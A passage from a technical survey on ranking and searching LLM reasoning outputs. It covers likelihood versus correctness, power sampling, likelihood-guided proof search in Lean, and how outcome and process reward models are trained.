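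The tasks also differed. Two of Taubenfeld and colleagues' four benchmarks were mathematics, the one subject where Zenn and Geiping found a clear positive relationship between likelihood and correctness. Even so, length-normalised probability only weakly predicted which answer was right in Taubenfeld and colleagues' data. A signal that weak can improve a vote only if the weights are similar enough for less probable answers to still count.

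### Longer reasoning and newer models

Zenn and Geiping limited answers to 3,072 tokens and turned off the long reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, which otherwise often hit the limit before reaching an answer. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested models that reason at length. They collected about 660,000 responses to questions from AIME and a difficult subset of GPQA, using five models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families.

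One of the scores, maximum log-probability, averages the log-probability of the most likely token at each position. It is close to the mean log-probability of the text, since the two differ only where sampling picked a different token. Another, the logit gap, is the difference in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each score ordered correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

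| What the score had to tell apart | Maximum log-probability | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model gets right more often or less often | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| Right and wrong answers to the same question | 52.8% | 61.5% |

On average, maximum log-probability was barely better than chance at the comparison a search has to make. Results varied widely between models, from 47.1% for the larger Gemma model to 66.7% for the smaller one. For GPT-OSS-20B, none of the four scores in the study exceeded 52.9%.

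An evaluation can easily hide this weakness by comparing answers across questions. Maximum log-probability correctly orders only 50.7% of pairs when the right and wrong answers come from the same question. The figure rises to 69.7% when answers are paired regardless of question, because about 99% of those pairs compare answers to different questions.

Step-level search has a further problem because a beam search has to discard most of its candidates well before they reach a final answer. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that the useful information in the logit gap was concentrated near the end of each response. When they computed the gap from only the opening tokens, it was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while scoring just the tokens of the final answer gave 63.3%.

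### One wrong fact and a wrong argument

Likelihood does much better on some kinds of error than on others. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) presents a detector that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct, and compares it with the model's own likelihood, using the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Each test item had a question or an opening passage and a few possible answers, and the likelihood method picked the answer with the highest mean log-probability.

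The researchers trained the detector only on reasoning questions but also tested it on FACTOR, where each wrong option is a correct passage with one fact changed, and on VitaminC, which asks whether a piece of evidence supports a claim.

| Test | Likelihood | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, average of eight benchmarks | 55.1% | 73.1% |
| FACTOR, wiki | 57.9% | 51.9% |
| FACTOR, news | 72.3% | 58.2% |
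| FACTOR, expert | 74.6% | 69.5% |
| VitaminC | 65.1% | 67.1% |

On reasoning, likelihood also scored lower on average than two simpler detectors, which averaged 59.5% and 64.7%, but it beat the full detector on all three FACTOR sets.

The two kinds of test differ in how much the options vary apart from correctness. In FACTOR, the right and wrong passages have nearly the same wording, length and style, so their effects on likelihood mostly cancel out. The remaining difference comes mainly from one fact, and a model trained on a lot of text about the subject will often assign the false version a lower likelihood. The options in a reasoning question are usually different statements, and a wrong one can be an ordinary thing to write. HellaSwag, the exception among the reasoning benchmarks, supports this reading. Likelihood scored 79.0% there, and the task is to choose the most plausible continuation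 of a described event, which is close to choosing the most likely text.

The candidates in a search are more like the reasoning options. Two attempts at a problem may use different methods, wording and amounts of explanation, and all of these affect likelihood. The generator also produced the errors in these candidates, and models tend to assign higher likelihood to their own errors than to errors made by others.

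The 18-point gap on reasoning reflects the detector's training on labelled answers as well as the weakness of likelihood, since the likelihood method had no training for the task. On FACTOR, likelihood had an advantage because the detector had not been trained on that kind of question. The test also used short, ready-made answers, so it is only indirect evidence about long solutions that a model writes itself.

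### Why likelihood and correctness come apart

A language model first learns by predicting existing text. At each position, training penalises it by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows a given context. A perfectly trained model would therefore give a sentence the probability that people would write it in that context, whether or not it is true.

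Suppose that 40 of every 100 people who write about the shirt problem say the cut and the rise cancel out, and one finds an unusual shortcut to the right price. An ideal predictor gives the mistake a probability of 0.4 and the shortcut 0.01. More training of the same kind would bring a real model closer to these probabilities, so it would not make the mistake less likely than the shortcut.

Much of a text's likelihood also has little to do with its content. In Zhou, Zhu and colleagues' data, the most likely token had an average log-probability of −0.264 where the model wrote a piece of a word and −0.022 where it wrote digits. A solution that is mostly calculation can therefore have a higher mean log-probability than one with more explanation, even if the calculations are wrong.

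Under some conditions, correct reasoning is likelier than incorrect reasoning because most of the text models learn from is correct. Zenn and Geiping call this argument too simple to hold in general.

Likelihood tracks correctness well when mistakes are scattered. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A model that learned this collection perfectly would make about ten spelling mistakes per story, and only about one story in 38,000 would have none. Yet the most probable story has no mistakes, because at every word the correct spelling is more likely than any misspelling. Searching for likely text would therefore produce far fewer mistakes than the model usually makes. Mathematics may be similar when there is a standard method and people go wrong in many different places. This would fit the good results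 on MATH500, but Zenn and Geiping did not test this explanation.

The reply fails when there are few distinct mistakes and many distinct good answers. In another of Yoshida and colleagues' examples, a small share of the training examples is replaced with ten bad outputs. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, one of them stays the most probable output until the bad outputs make up a third of the data. An abstract of a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions, each so improbable that a bad output becomes the most probable once the bad ones exceed about 8 in 10³⁰. In both cases the model has learned its data perfectly, and random sampling from it would almost never produce the bad abstract.

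This also helps explain the empty responses. When LLaMA-7B's most probable response was not empty, the prompt was mostly a request for a fact with a single answer. Mathematics problems fall in between because they have one correct answer but many ways to write the solution.

Likelihood can favor a wrong answer even when most writing about a topic, such as percentages, is correct. A search ranks candidates for one question, and most writing about that particular question may be wrong, especially if it is a trick question.

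Post-training can reward a model for correct answers or for following instructions, which makes such responses more likely regardless of how common they were in the pretraining text. As we would expect, the correlation between likelihood and correctness on IFEval shifts from negative in base models to slightly positive in post-trained models. But among several answers to the same question, the correlations for Zenn and Geiping's post-trained models were still centred on zero.

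## Where search by likelihood works

Search by likelihood has worked best in mathematics. On competition problems, small models become much more accurate when a program steers them towards likelier solutions, sometimes almost as accurate as reinforcement learning makes them. In formal theorem proving, a search ordered by likelihood has beaten systems that used a trained value model.

### The power distribution

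Most of the work on competition problems starts from the power distribution. It raises the probability of each complete text to a power α above 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π(text) = P(text)^α / Z, where Z is the sum of P(text)^α over all possible texts

If one text is twice as likely as another, at α = 4 it becomes 16 times as likely. As α grows, the distribution concentrates on the most likely text.

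Low-temperature sampling is similar in that a temperature of 1/α raises the probability of each next token to the power α, but it rescales after every token, so it ignores what each token leads to. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) show the difference in *Scalable Power Sampling* with an imaginary model that has to add 2 and 2. The model first chooses either to plan (probability 0.4) or to guess (probability 0.6). Planning gives the right answer 95% of the time, and guessing 55%.

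| Text | Model's own probability | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, right answer | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Plan, wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guess, right answer | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Guess, wrong answer | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| All right answers | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The low temperature exaggerates the model's initial preference for guessing. The power distribution compares whole texts, and the likeliest whole text starts with planning.

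The example depends on the planned solution having only one wording. Suppose the model could phrase it in ten equally likely ways, each with probability 0.038. Planning would then make up only 0.1% of the power distribution, and right answers would make up 69%, slightly less than under plain sampling. Raising probabilities to a power makes the problem of divided probability worse.

### Karan and Du's sampler

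Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because the sum covers every possible text. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got around this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that only needs the ratio of two texts' probabilities, in which Z cancels. Their version works like this, with α = 4:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
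3. The program accepts or rejects the new version at random, using the probability below.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the model writes the next block.

The probability of accepting a rewrite is

min(1, [P(new) / P(old)]^α × q(old) / q(new)),

where q is the probability that the rewriting procedure would produce that version. The q terms correct for versions that come up often only because the procedure favours them. With enough rounds, the results would follow the power distribution exactly.

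Karan and Du compared this with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. The GRPO models had trained on competition mathematics. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
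| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, with no training and no verifier. However, low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained on MATH500. The pattern was similar for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 62.8% on the same benchmark at low temperature, 70.6% with power sampling and 74.0% with GRPO.

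The widest gap was on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model, where power sampling scored 73.2% and GRPO 13.4%. But the model scored 21.3% before GRPO training, so the training had made it worse at programming, and the gap is a poor measure of how good the sampler is.

Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. When Karan and Du counted a MATH500 problem as solved if any of several attempts was right, GRPO gained little from extra attempts, while power sampling kept improving until it matched the original model. Power sampling requires more computation, generating about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

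### Faster samplers

Ji and colleagues avoid the repeated rewriting by working out what low-temperature sampling leaves out. Under the power distribution, the weight of a possible next token is

P(token | text so far)^α × ζ(token),

where ζ adds up the probabilities of all continuations after that token, each raised to the power α. Low-temperature sampling uses only the first factor. In the example above, ζ is 0.81 for planning and 0.13 for guessing, which is enough to reverse the preference for guessing.

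The program estimates ζ by sampling eight continuations for each of eight candidates. On MATH500, this cut the time per question for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes, and accuracy was 75.8%. A plain majority vote over 16 samples was more accurate, at 78.9%.

Other samplers concentrate the rewriting where the model is unsure. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling* (a different paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's), argue that a random position usually falls in the middle of a routine calculation, long after the model chose its method. Their sampler is more likely to rewrite from positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. In a test on MATH500, 16 rewrites from such positions gave about 10 different final answers on average, compared with 7.5 from positions without a jump. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample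 Where You Struggle*, skip the rewriting in blocks where the model is never very unsure. This made their sampler up to 12.6 times as fast as Karan and Du's on the same software.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu also reran three earlier samplers on five models, with eight runs for each combination. On MATH500, the samplers beat low temperature in 14 of 15 comparisons, often by several points. On GPQA, they beat it on only one of the five models. The new sampler beat low temperature on GPQA with all five models, but by only 0.3 to 2.4 points.

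### The sharpening theory

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, had already given a theoretical account of why favouring likely text might help. They observe that models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. Similarly, computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can be intractable. A model might therefore contain good answers that ordinary sampling rarely reaches. Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" to mean shifting a model towards the responses that the model itself scores highest, and they mostly study the case where the score is the summed log-probability.

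One way to sharpen a model is to use best-of-N to select its most likely samples, then train it on them so that it no longer needs to draw N samples. Another is reinforcement learning with the log-probability as the reward and a penalty for moving away from the original model. If this training reaches its optimum, the result is exactly a power distribution, with a higher α when the penalty is weaker.

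The number of samples this takes depends on what Huang and colleagues call coverage, the average of 1 / P(most likely response) over the questions. If the most likely response has a probability of 1 in 500, a program needs on the order of 500 samples to come across it. They prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples and scores responses can avoid this dependence on coverage.

Finding the most likely solution takes too much computation when the reasoning is long. A 200-token solution with a summed log-probability of −30 has a probability of about 1 in 10 trillion, and the most likely solution may not be much more probable. Huang and colleagues therefore also give a looser version of the theory, which accepts responses nearly as likely as the most likely one.

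The theory explains how to reach the most likely responses and assumes that they are good ones. To test this assumption, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses and kept the most likely one, then compared this method with always taking the most likely next token. Across seven models and six tasks, best-of-50 was often more accurate. They also plotted the likelihoods of solutions to competition problems, and correct solutions had noticeably higher likelihoods than incorrect ones. However, the plot used one solution per problem, so the difference may partly reflect how hard the problems were.

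### Do the samplers reach the power distribution?

If the theory behind power sampling is right, a sampler that matches the power distribution more closely should produce better reasoning. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) tested this in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* and found that existing samplers don't come close to matching the distribution with realistic amounts of computation.

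In 400-step runs, Karan and Du's algorithm behaved more and more like a simple hill climber as α rose. The hill climber judges rewrites by their likelihood and ignores the q terms. The log-likelihoods of the old and new versions of a block differ by tens of nats, so likelihood decides whether almost every rewrite is accepted, and the sampler settles on one likely text instead of exploring.

Ji and colleagues' method has a related problem. It averages the probabilities of a few continuations, raised to the power α − 1, and these can differ by hundreds of nats. The largest term then almost entirely determines the average, so the program picks the candidate with the most likely continuation, whatever the value of α.

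Power-SMC, another sampler from 2026, generates many texts in parallel, gives each a weight, and occasionally replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. Talwar and colleagues started it with 64 texts. Within 64 tokens, only about eight still carried meaningful weight, and the final texts had only six distinct openings among them. On the question they plot, changing α from 1.5 to 4 hardly affected the likelihood of the results.

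All three samplers therefore behave like searches for likely text. To test whether a search would do as well, Talwar and colleagues built one without the theory behind the samplers. It generates 16 texts in parallel at low temperature. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four with the highest log-probability and copies them to get back to 16. This is step-level beam search with a step of 64 tokens.

The table gives accuracy on MATH500, then on GPQA. The last row is a model that they trained to match the power distribution.

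| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Best-of-N, summed log-probability | 62.6 / 32.2 | 75.9 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.6 |
| Best-of-N, mean log-probability | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Keep 4 of 16 every 64 tokens | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
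| Trained to match | collapsed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On MATH500, the simple search came within a point of Power-SMC on every model. With the base model, it also clearly beat best-of-N, although both methods rank texts by summed log-probability. One likely reason is that the search compares unfinished texts of equal length, so the sum doesn't favour short ones. Choosing between texts before they are finished also lets the search build on good openings.

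On GPQA, the simple search did worse than low temperature on all three models, by 1.7 to 2.9 points. The test has only 198 questions, so 2.5 points is about five questions, and any one of these gaps could be due to chance. But all three gaps are in the same direction, and Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu also found little or no gain on GPQA in their reruns. Zenn and Geiping's results suggest why, since MATH500 was their only benchmark where likelier answers to the same question were, on average, more often right.

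Talwar and colleagues then trained models to follow the power distribution directly, using the kind of reinforcement learning that Huang and colleagues describe. They raised α in stages from 1.5 to 4 and could measure how close each model came to the target. The instruction-tuned Qwen model got the best scores in the table. The trained Phi-3.5-mini did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500, although it matched the target better.

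The Qwen base model collapsed into very short answers, and Talwar and colleagues report no score for it. This is the same length bias as before, but α multiplies it. In the earlier table of invented trajectories, the short wrong one had a log-likelihood 12 nats higher than the long correct one, which made it about 160,000 times as likely. At α = 4 the gap grows to 48 nats, and the factor to about 7 × 10²⁰. Talwar and colleagues think the instruction-tuned model didn't collapse because its earlier training had taught it how long an answer should be.

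The samplers avoid the collapse because they never reach their target distribution, much as ordinary beam search avoided empty translations by failing to find them. Karan and Du's results may show the same thing. Their sampler's solutions on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for plain sampling, but a sampler that reached its target should tend to favour shorter texts.

Talwar and colleagues conclude that the gains come from selecting likely text, and that best-of-N recovers much of them. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu provide evidence against the claim about best-of-N. They gave best-of-N the same number of tokens as their sampler and ranked its answers by mean log-probability. Their sampler scored higher in all six comparisons using ordinary samples and in five of six using low-temperature samples. They did not compare it with a search that selects during generation, which was the strongest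 simple method on MATH500 for two of Talwar and colleagues' three models. The two sets of results are consistent if the benefit comes from selecting during generation, whether or not the method is designed to sample from the power distribution.

### Proof search

Search by likelihood is easier in formal theorem proving, where the model writes proofs in a language such as Lean and a program checks every step. The proof's current state lists what remains to be proved, and the model suggests tactics, which are commands that change the state.

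BFS-Prover, which Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, introduced in February 2025, searches for proofs like this:

1. The program takes the highest-scoring state from a queue.
2. The model writes a few possible tactics, two in the main test.
3. Lean runs each tactic. If it causes an error, that branch ends. If it works, the new state joins the queue, and if nothing remains to be proved, the search is over.

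The score of a state is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tactics that led to it, divided by L^c, where L is the number of tactics and c is a setting between 0 and 1. For example, one path might have four tactics and a sum of −6, and another nine tactics and a sum of −9. With c = 0, the shorter path ranks higher (−6 against −9). With c = 0.5, they tie at −3, and with c = 1, the longer path ranks higher (−1 against −1.5). The main test used c = 0.5.

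Other researchers had expected this kind of search to do badly, because it neglects unlikely steps and long proofs. Many provers therefore train a value model, or critic, to judge how promising a state is. Xin and colleagues compared their results with published ones on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems written in formal language:

| Prover | Uses a critic | Maximum tactics per problem | Problems solved |
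|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | Yes | 4.9 million | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver | Yes | 1.9 million | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover | No | 2.5 million | 70.8% |

Combining searches with c set to 0, 0.5 and 1 raised BFS-Prover's total to 72.95%. This shows that a prover can do very well without a critic. It doesn't show that likelihood orders states better than a critic does, because the three systems used different models and training data, and nobody swapped the scores while keeping the rest fixed. Much of BFS-Prover's advantage may come from a model that writes better tactics, since with a budget of only about 77,000 tactics it already solved 65.0%, nearly as many problems as InternLM's prover solved with 4.9 million.

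The likelihood in BFS-Prover also contains a lot of information from the checker. Xin and colleagues ran the search on about 900,000 unproved statements, trained the model on the tactics from successful proofs, and repeated this for ten rounds. In each round they set aside the problems that the model could already solve with its most probable tactics so that it learned from harder ones. Finally, they trained the model to prefer tactics from finished proofs over ones that had caused errors, though this added less than half a point. As a result, a tactic's probability partly reflects how often similar tactics have led to proofs, which is close to what a critic learns.

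The checker also makes ranking mistakes much less harmful. Best-of-N returns a wrong answer if it ranks a wrong solution first, whereas BFS-Prover only wastes some time if it ranks a useless state first, because Lean rejects false proofs regardless of the likelihood the model assigns them. A low-ranked state also stays in the queue, while beam search would have deleted it. The likelihood ranking only has to lead the search to a correct proof before the budget runs out. Even this can take a lot of compute, since going from 64 attempts per problem to 2,048 raised the success rate by only about six points.

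### When sharpening helps

Without a checker, likelihood has to favour correct solutions over wrong ones for the question at hand. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, make this exact. Let A be the chance that a text drawn from the power distribution is correct. Then, as α increases, A changes at the rate

dA/dα = A × (1 − A) × (average log-probability of correct texts − average log-probability of wrong texts),

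with both averages taken under the power distribution at the current α. More sharpening helps when correct texts are likelier on average, and hurts when they are less likely. The effect is small when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong.

Accuracy can change direction as α increases. In the version of the planning example with ten wordings, the right answers start out less likely on average than the wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 71% at α = 1 to 63% at α = 2. It then recovers to 69% at α = 4 and eventually approaches 100%, because the single most likely text is a guess that happens to be right. If that text had been wrong, accuracy would have approached zero.

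Real questions differ in the same way. Xiao and colleagues tried five values of α on 20 MATH500 questions with Karan and Du's sampler. One question did best at α = 16, while another already reached perfect accuracy at α = 2. Using α = 4 for every question lowered accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points compared with the best value for each. This figure somewhat overstates the loss, because the best of five noisy results is partly best by chance.

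Because the correct answers aren't known in advance, Xiao and colleagues use agreement among samples as a substitute for correctness. Their program raises α if the answers that many samples share also tend to be more likely, and lowers it otherwise. The program reached 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 74.8% for Karan and Du's sampler. But it also takes a majority vote at the end, and a plain majority vote had already reached 78.9% in Ji and colleagues' tests.

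For search by likelihood to work, correct solutions must be likelier than incorrect ones, and the model must write them at least occasionally. Most successes are on problems the model can already solve fairly often. Zenn and Geiping also found that likelihood tracks correctness best on such problems. Every model Talwar and colleagues tested on MATH500 solved at least 38% of the problems with plain sampling. BFS-Prover's model was trained on ten rounds of its own successful proofs before it was tested.

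The successful methods also limit the bias towards short text. The simple search compares texts of equal length, BFS-Prover divides by a power of the number of tactics, and instruction-tuned models have learned when an answer is finished. Karan and Du's sampler has no such correction and relies on stopping well short of its target, so giving it much more computation could eventually make its answers worse.

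## How learned verifiers are trained and turned into a ranking

A verifier is a model trained to predict correctness labels, which people or a program with an answer key assign to many examples of reasoning. Verifiers differ mainly in what the labels measure and in what the model outputs.

### Labels from final answers

The outcome reward model goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, who trained one on grade-school problems like this:

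1. They trained a generator on about 7,500 problems with written solutions.
2. The generator wrote 100 new solutions to each problem.
3. A program labelled each solution 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise.
4. They trained a separate language model, the verifier, to predict the label.

This produced about 750,000 labelled solutions that nobody had to read. The verifier's input is the question and the solution so far, and it outputs a number after every token. The loss is the squared error, added up over the tokens:

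loss = Σₖ (prediction after token k − label)²

Best-of-N uses the verifier's prediction after the last token as the solution's score. When the verifier chose from 100 solutions, a generator with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered only once.

Training an outcome reward model with the same label on every token still gives it the target that a step-level search needs, even though a wrong solution may start well. If 30 of every 100 solutions that begin with a certain prefix end up right, the prediction that minimises the squared error after that prefix is 0.3, which is its continuation value. But most prefixes occur in only one sampled solution, so the model is trained on a single 0 or 1 for each of them and has to generalise from similar prefixes.

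In *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this noise by labelling each token with an estimated probability of reaching the right answer. They compared the value model's predictions with estimates from 256 solutions per test problem. The typical error was 0.26, compared with 0.28 for an outcome reward model, and the difference was even smaller with a second generator.

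Final-answer labels also reward solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### Labels for each step

A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark the steps of solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They mostly selected solutions that were wrong but that their current verifier rated highly, because the verifier must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly.

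The verifier takes the question and the solution as input and, after each step, predicts a single token that stands for that step's label. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct label token, as in ordinary language-model training. Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first mistake, so for a wrong solution, the labels give the location of that mistake, while the final answer shows only that the solution is wrong.

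Lightman and colleagues' best process reward model (PRM) solved 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. It beat an outcome reward model at every number of solutions, but the two had different training data. The researchers therefore also trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of human labellers. Training on step labels still worked better than training on outcome labels. Other researchers had earlier found little difference between the two on grade-school problems.

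Human labels are expensive, so the makers of Math-Shepherd, a dataset from 2024, had a language model produce them. The model completes each prefix several times, and the results determine the label of the prefix's last step. According to Lee and colleagues, there are two versions. A hard label is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. A soft label is the share of completions that do. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, where r is the label and f the verifier's prediction:

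loss = −[r log f + (1 − r) log(1 − f)]

By the estimate of Zhou and colleagues, Math-Shepherd needed about 36 million completions from a 7-billion-parameter model, at eight per step.

Hard labels lose a lot of information. With eight completions, a prefix whose continuation value is 0.2 has an 83% chance of being labelled 1, which is not far below the chance for a prefix whose value is 0.9. Even a prefix with a value of 0.05 has a 34% chance. Soft labels are noisy too, but on average they equal the continuation value.

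Both versions can also penalise a good beginning. Lee and colleagues point out that a step gets a label of 0 even if only its last few tokens are wrong. In one of their examples, a PRM scored two wrong steps at 0.710 and 0.661 and two correct ones at 0.657 and 0.648. A beam search that keeps the two highest-scoring prefixes would have discarded both correct ones.

Labels from completions can also measure progress. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a PRM for writing software tests. Each step's label usually comes from comparing the success rate after the step with the rate before it. People checked 450 of these labels and changed 46.

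### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

A step label can answer either of two questions:

- **Step correctness:** is every step so far correct?
- **Continuation value:** how likely is the generator to reach a right answer from here?

The shirt problem, in which an 80-dollar price is cut by 25% and raised by 25%, shows the difference. Suppose the generator solves it 35% of the time from scratch (the numbers are invented).

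| First step | Probability that it is correct | Continuation value |
|---|---|---|
| "The shirt costs 80 dollars, and the shop changes the price twice." | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| "A quarter of 80 is 20, so the price drops to 60." | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| "The price first drops by 25 dollars, to 55." | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| "A 25% cut and a 25% rise cancel out." | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The first sentence restates the problem, so it is almost certainly correct but brings the generator no closer to the answer. A search that ranks by step correctness and keeps one prefix would choose it over the useful calculation, and could choose another correct but unhelpful sentence in the next round.

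The two wrong steps have the same step correctness but different continuation values, because the generator may correct an arithmetic slip more easily than a mistaken principle.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) formally defines a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it. Unlike continuation value, which measures how probable success is, step correctness under this definition measures only whether success is still possible. The definition also assumes that a solution with any incorrect step ends in a wrong answer, which is false for models that find and fix their own mistakes.

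Labelling rules often mix whether a step is correct with whether it helps reach the answer. *AutoPRM* (2024) asked people to find the first step that was incorrect or that made the right answer unreachable without a revision. Lightman and colleagues allowed a neutral label for steps that are valid but poor suggestions, and left open whether to count these as positive or negative. *VersaPRM* (2025) has an "OK" label for correct steps that add little, such as restating earlier information.

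Continuation value also has a drawback, since a prefix can lead to the right answer for bad reasons. If the task is to write a proof, the correctness of the steps matters most, and there may be no final answer to check.

### Carrying a score from step to step

An ordinary PRM reads the whole prefix each time, but nothing in its training requires the scores of successive prefixes to fit together. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, add such a requirement with a method called conditional reward modelling. Their verifier predicts h(t), the probability that the solution goes irrecoverably wrong at step t, given that it hadn't done so before. The score of a prefix is the probability that this hasn't happened yet:

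S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If h is 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30 for three steps, S falls from 0.98 to 0.93 to 0.65.

For a solution with T steps and a right answer, the loss is −log S(T). For one with a wrong answer, it is −log(1 − S(T)), plus a term that rewards the model for placing the mistake at the labelled step. Without this extra term, choosing the best of 128 solutions from a 3-billion-parameter generator gave 38.2% accuracy on MATH500, less than the 44.8% of a majority vote. With it, accuracy was 56.6%.

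Zhang and colleagues' description of S(t) as the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer is true only at the last step. Before then, S(t) doesn't account for mistakes the generator could still make. For example, the sentence that restates the shirt problem would score close to 1, even though the generator fails to reach the correct answer from there 65% of the time.

Since S(t) can never rise, this verifier also has no way to represent a corrected mistake. The method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* does. For each step, its verifier predicts a break probability, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability, that it fixes an existing error. The score is then

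P(sound now) = P(sound before) × (1 − break) + P(unsound before) × repair

Suppose a prefix scores 0.90 and the next step probably contains a mistake, with a break probability of 0.90. The score drops to 0.09. If the following step corrects the mistake, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.80, the score recovers to 0.81. Without the repair term, it would stay at 0.09.

The training loss is the sum of the cross-entropy on every labelled step and on the final state, which uses the final answer as its label. Because each score depends on the ones before it, the loss on the final state also trains the predictions for earlier steps. Blocking this effect lowered beam-search accuracy, averaged over two mathematics benchmarks, from 72.2% to 65.5%. Removing repairs instead lowered it to 68.9%.

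Another experiment in the same paper shows how much each kind of label contributes. ProcessBench tests how well a verifier finds errors in solutions.

| Training labels | Beam search | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| Final answers only | 69.5% | 56.2% |
| Both | 72.2% | 65.8% |

Final-answer labels helped the search more, while step labels were slightly better for finding errors. We would expect this if search depends on continuation value and error-finding depends on step correctness. But the comparison is confounded, because the labels came from different datasets and each training batch had three solutions with final-answer labels for every one with step labels.

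### Learning from comparisons

A verifier can also learn from pairs of prefixes for the same problem. Zhou and colleagues measure a prefix's gain, the solve rate with the prefix minus the rate without it, using six small language models that each complete every prefix eight times. They put the six gains on a common scale, average them, and label which prefix in each pair has the higher average. Some pairs come from different solutions and have nearly equal lengths, so the verifier can't just learn to prefer longer prefixes.

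The verifier gives each prefix a single number U. For prefixes a and b, the Bradley–Terry loss, a standard loss for comparisons, is

loss = −[t log σ(U(a) − U(b)) + (1 − t) log(1 − σ(U(a) − U(b)))],

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and t is 1 if a is better, 0 if b is better and 0.5 for a tie. A difference of 1 between the scores means that the model gives a about a 73% chance of being better. The score itself has no absolute meaning, since adding 10 to every score for a question leaves the loss unchanged. Search within one question doesn't need more than that.

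Within a question, averaging the gains gives the same ranking as a weighted average of the six models' continuation values. The verifier therefore estimates how useful a prefix is to these small models, which may differ from how useful it is to the generator. In one test, giving more weight to the weaker models worked better with an 8-billion-parameter generator, and giving more weight to the stronger models worked better with a 32-billion-parameter one.

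The table compares the new methods in beam search on MATH500, at the largest budget each paper tested. Only numbers in the same column are comparable, because the generators and training data differ between columns.

| Verifier training | Zhang and colleagues | *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 60.7% | 74.9% | – |
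| Steps, as an ordinary PRM | 60.1% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Conditional reward modelling | 64.1% | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Reasoning state propagation | – | 79.8% | – |
| Gain comparisons | – | – | 78.0% |

The generators were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct respectively. Each paper's own method came first in its column. Conditional reward modelling came first in the paper that introduced it, but in the middle column it did worse than a verifier trained only on final answers, even though the researchers had given it extra final-answer training. The order of the newest methods is therefore uncertain, and no column includes both reasoning state propagation and gain comparisons.

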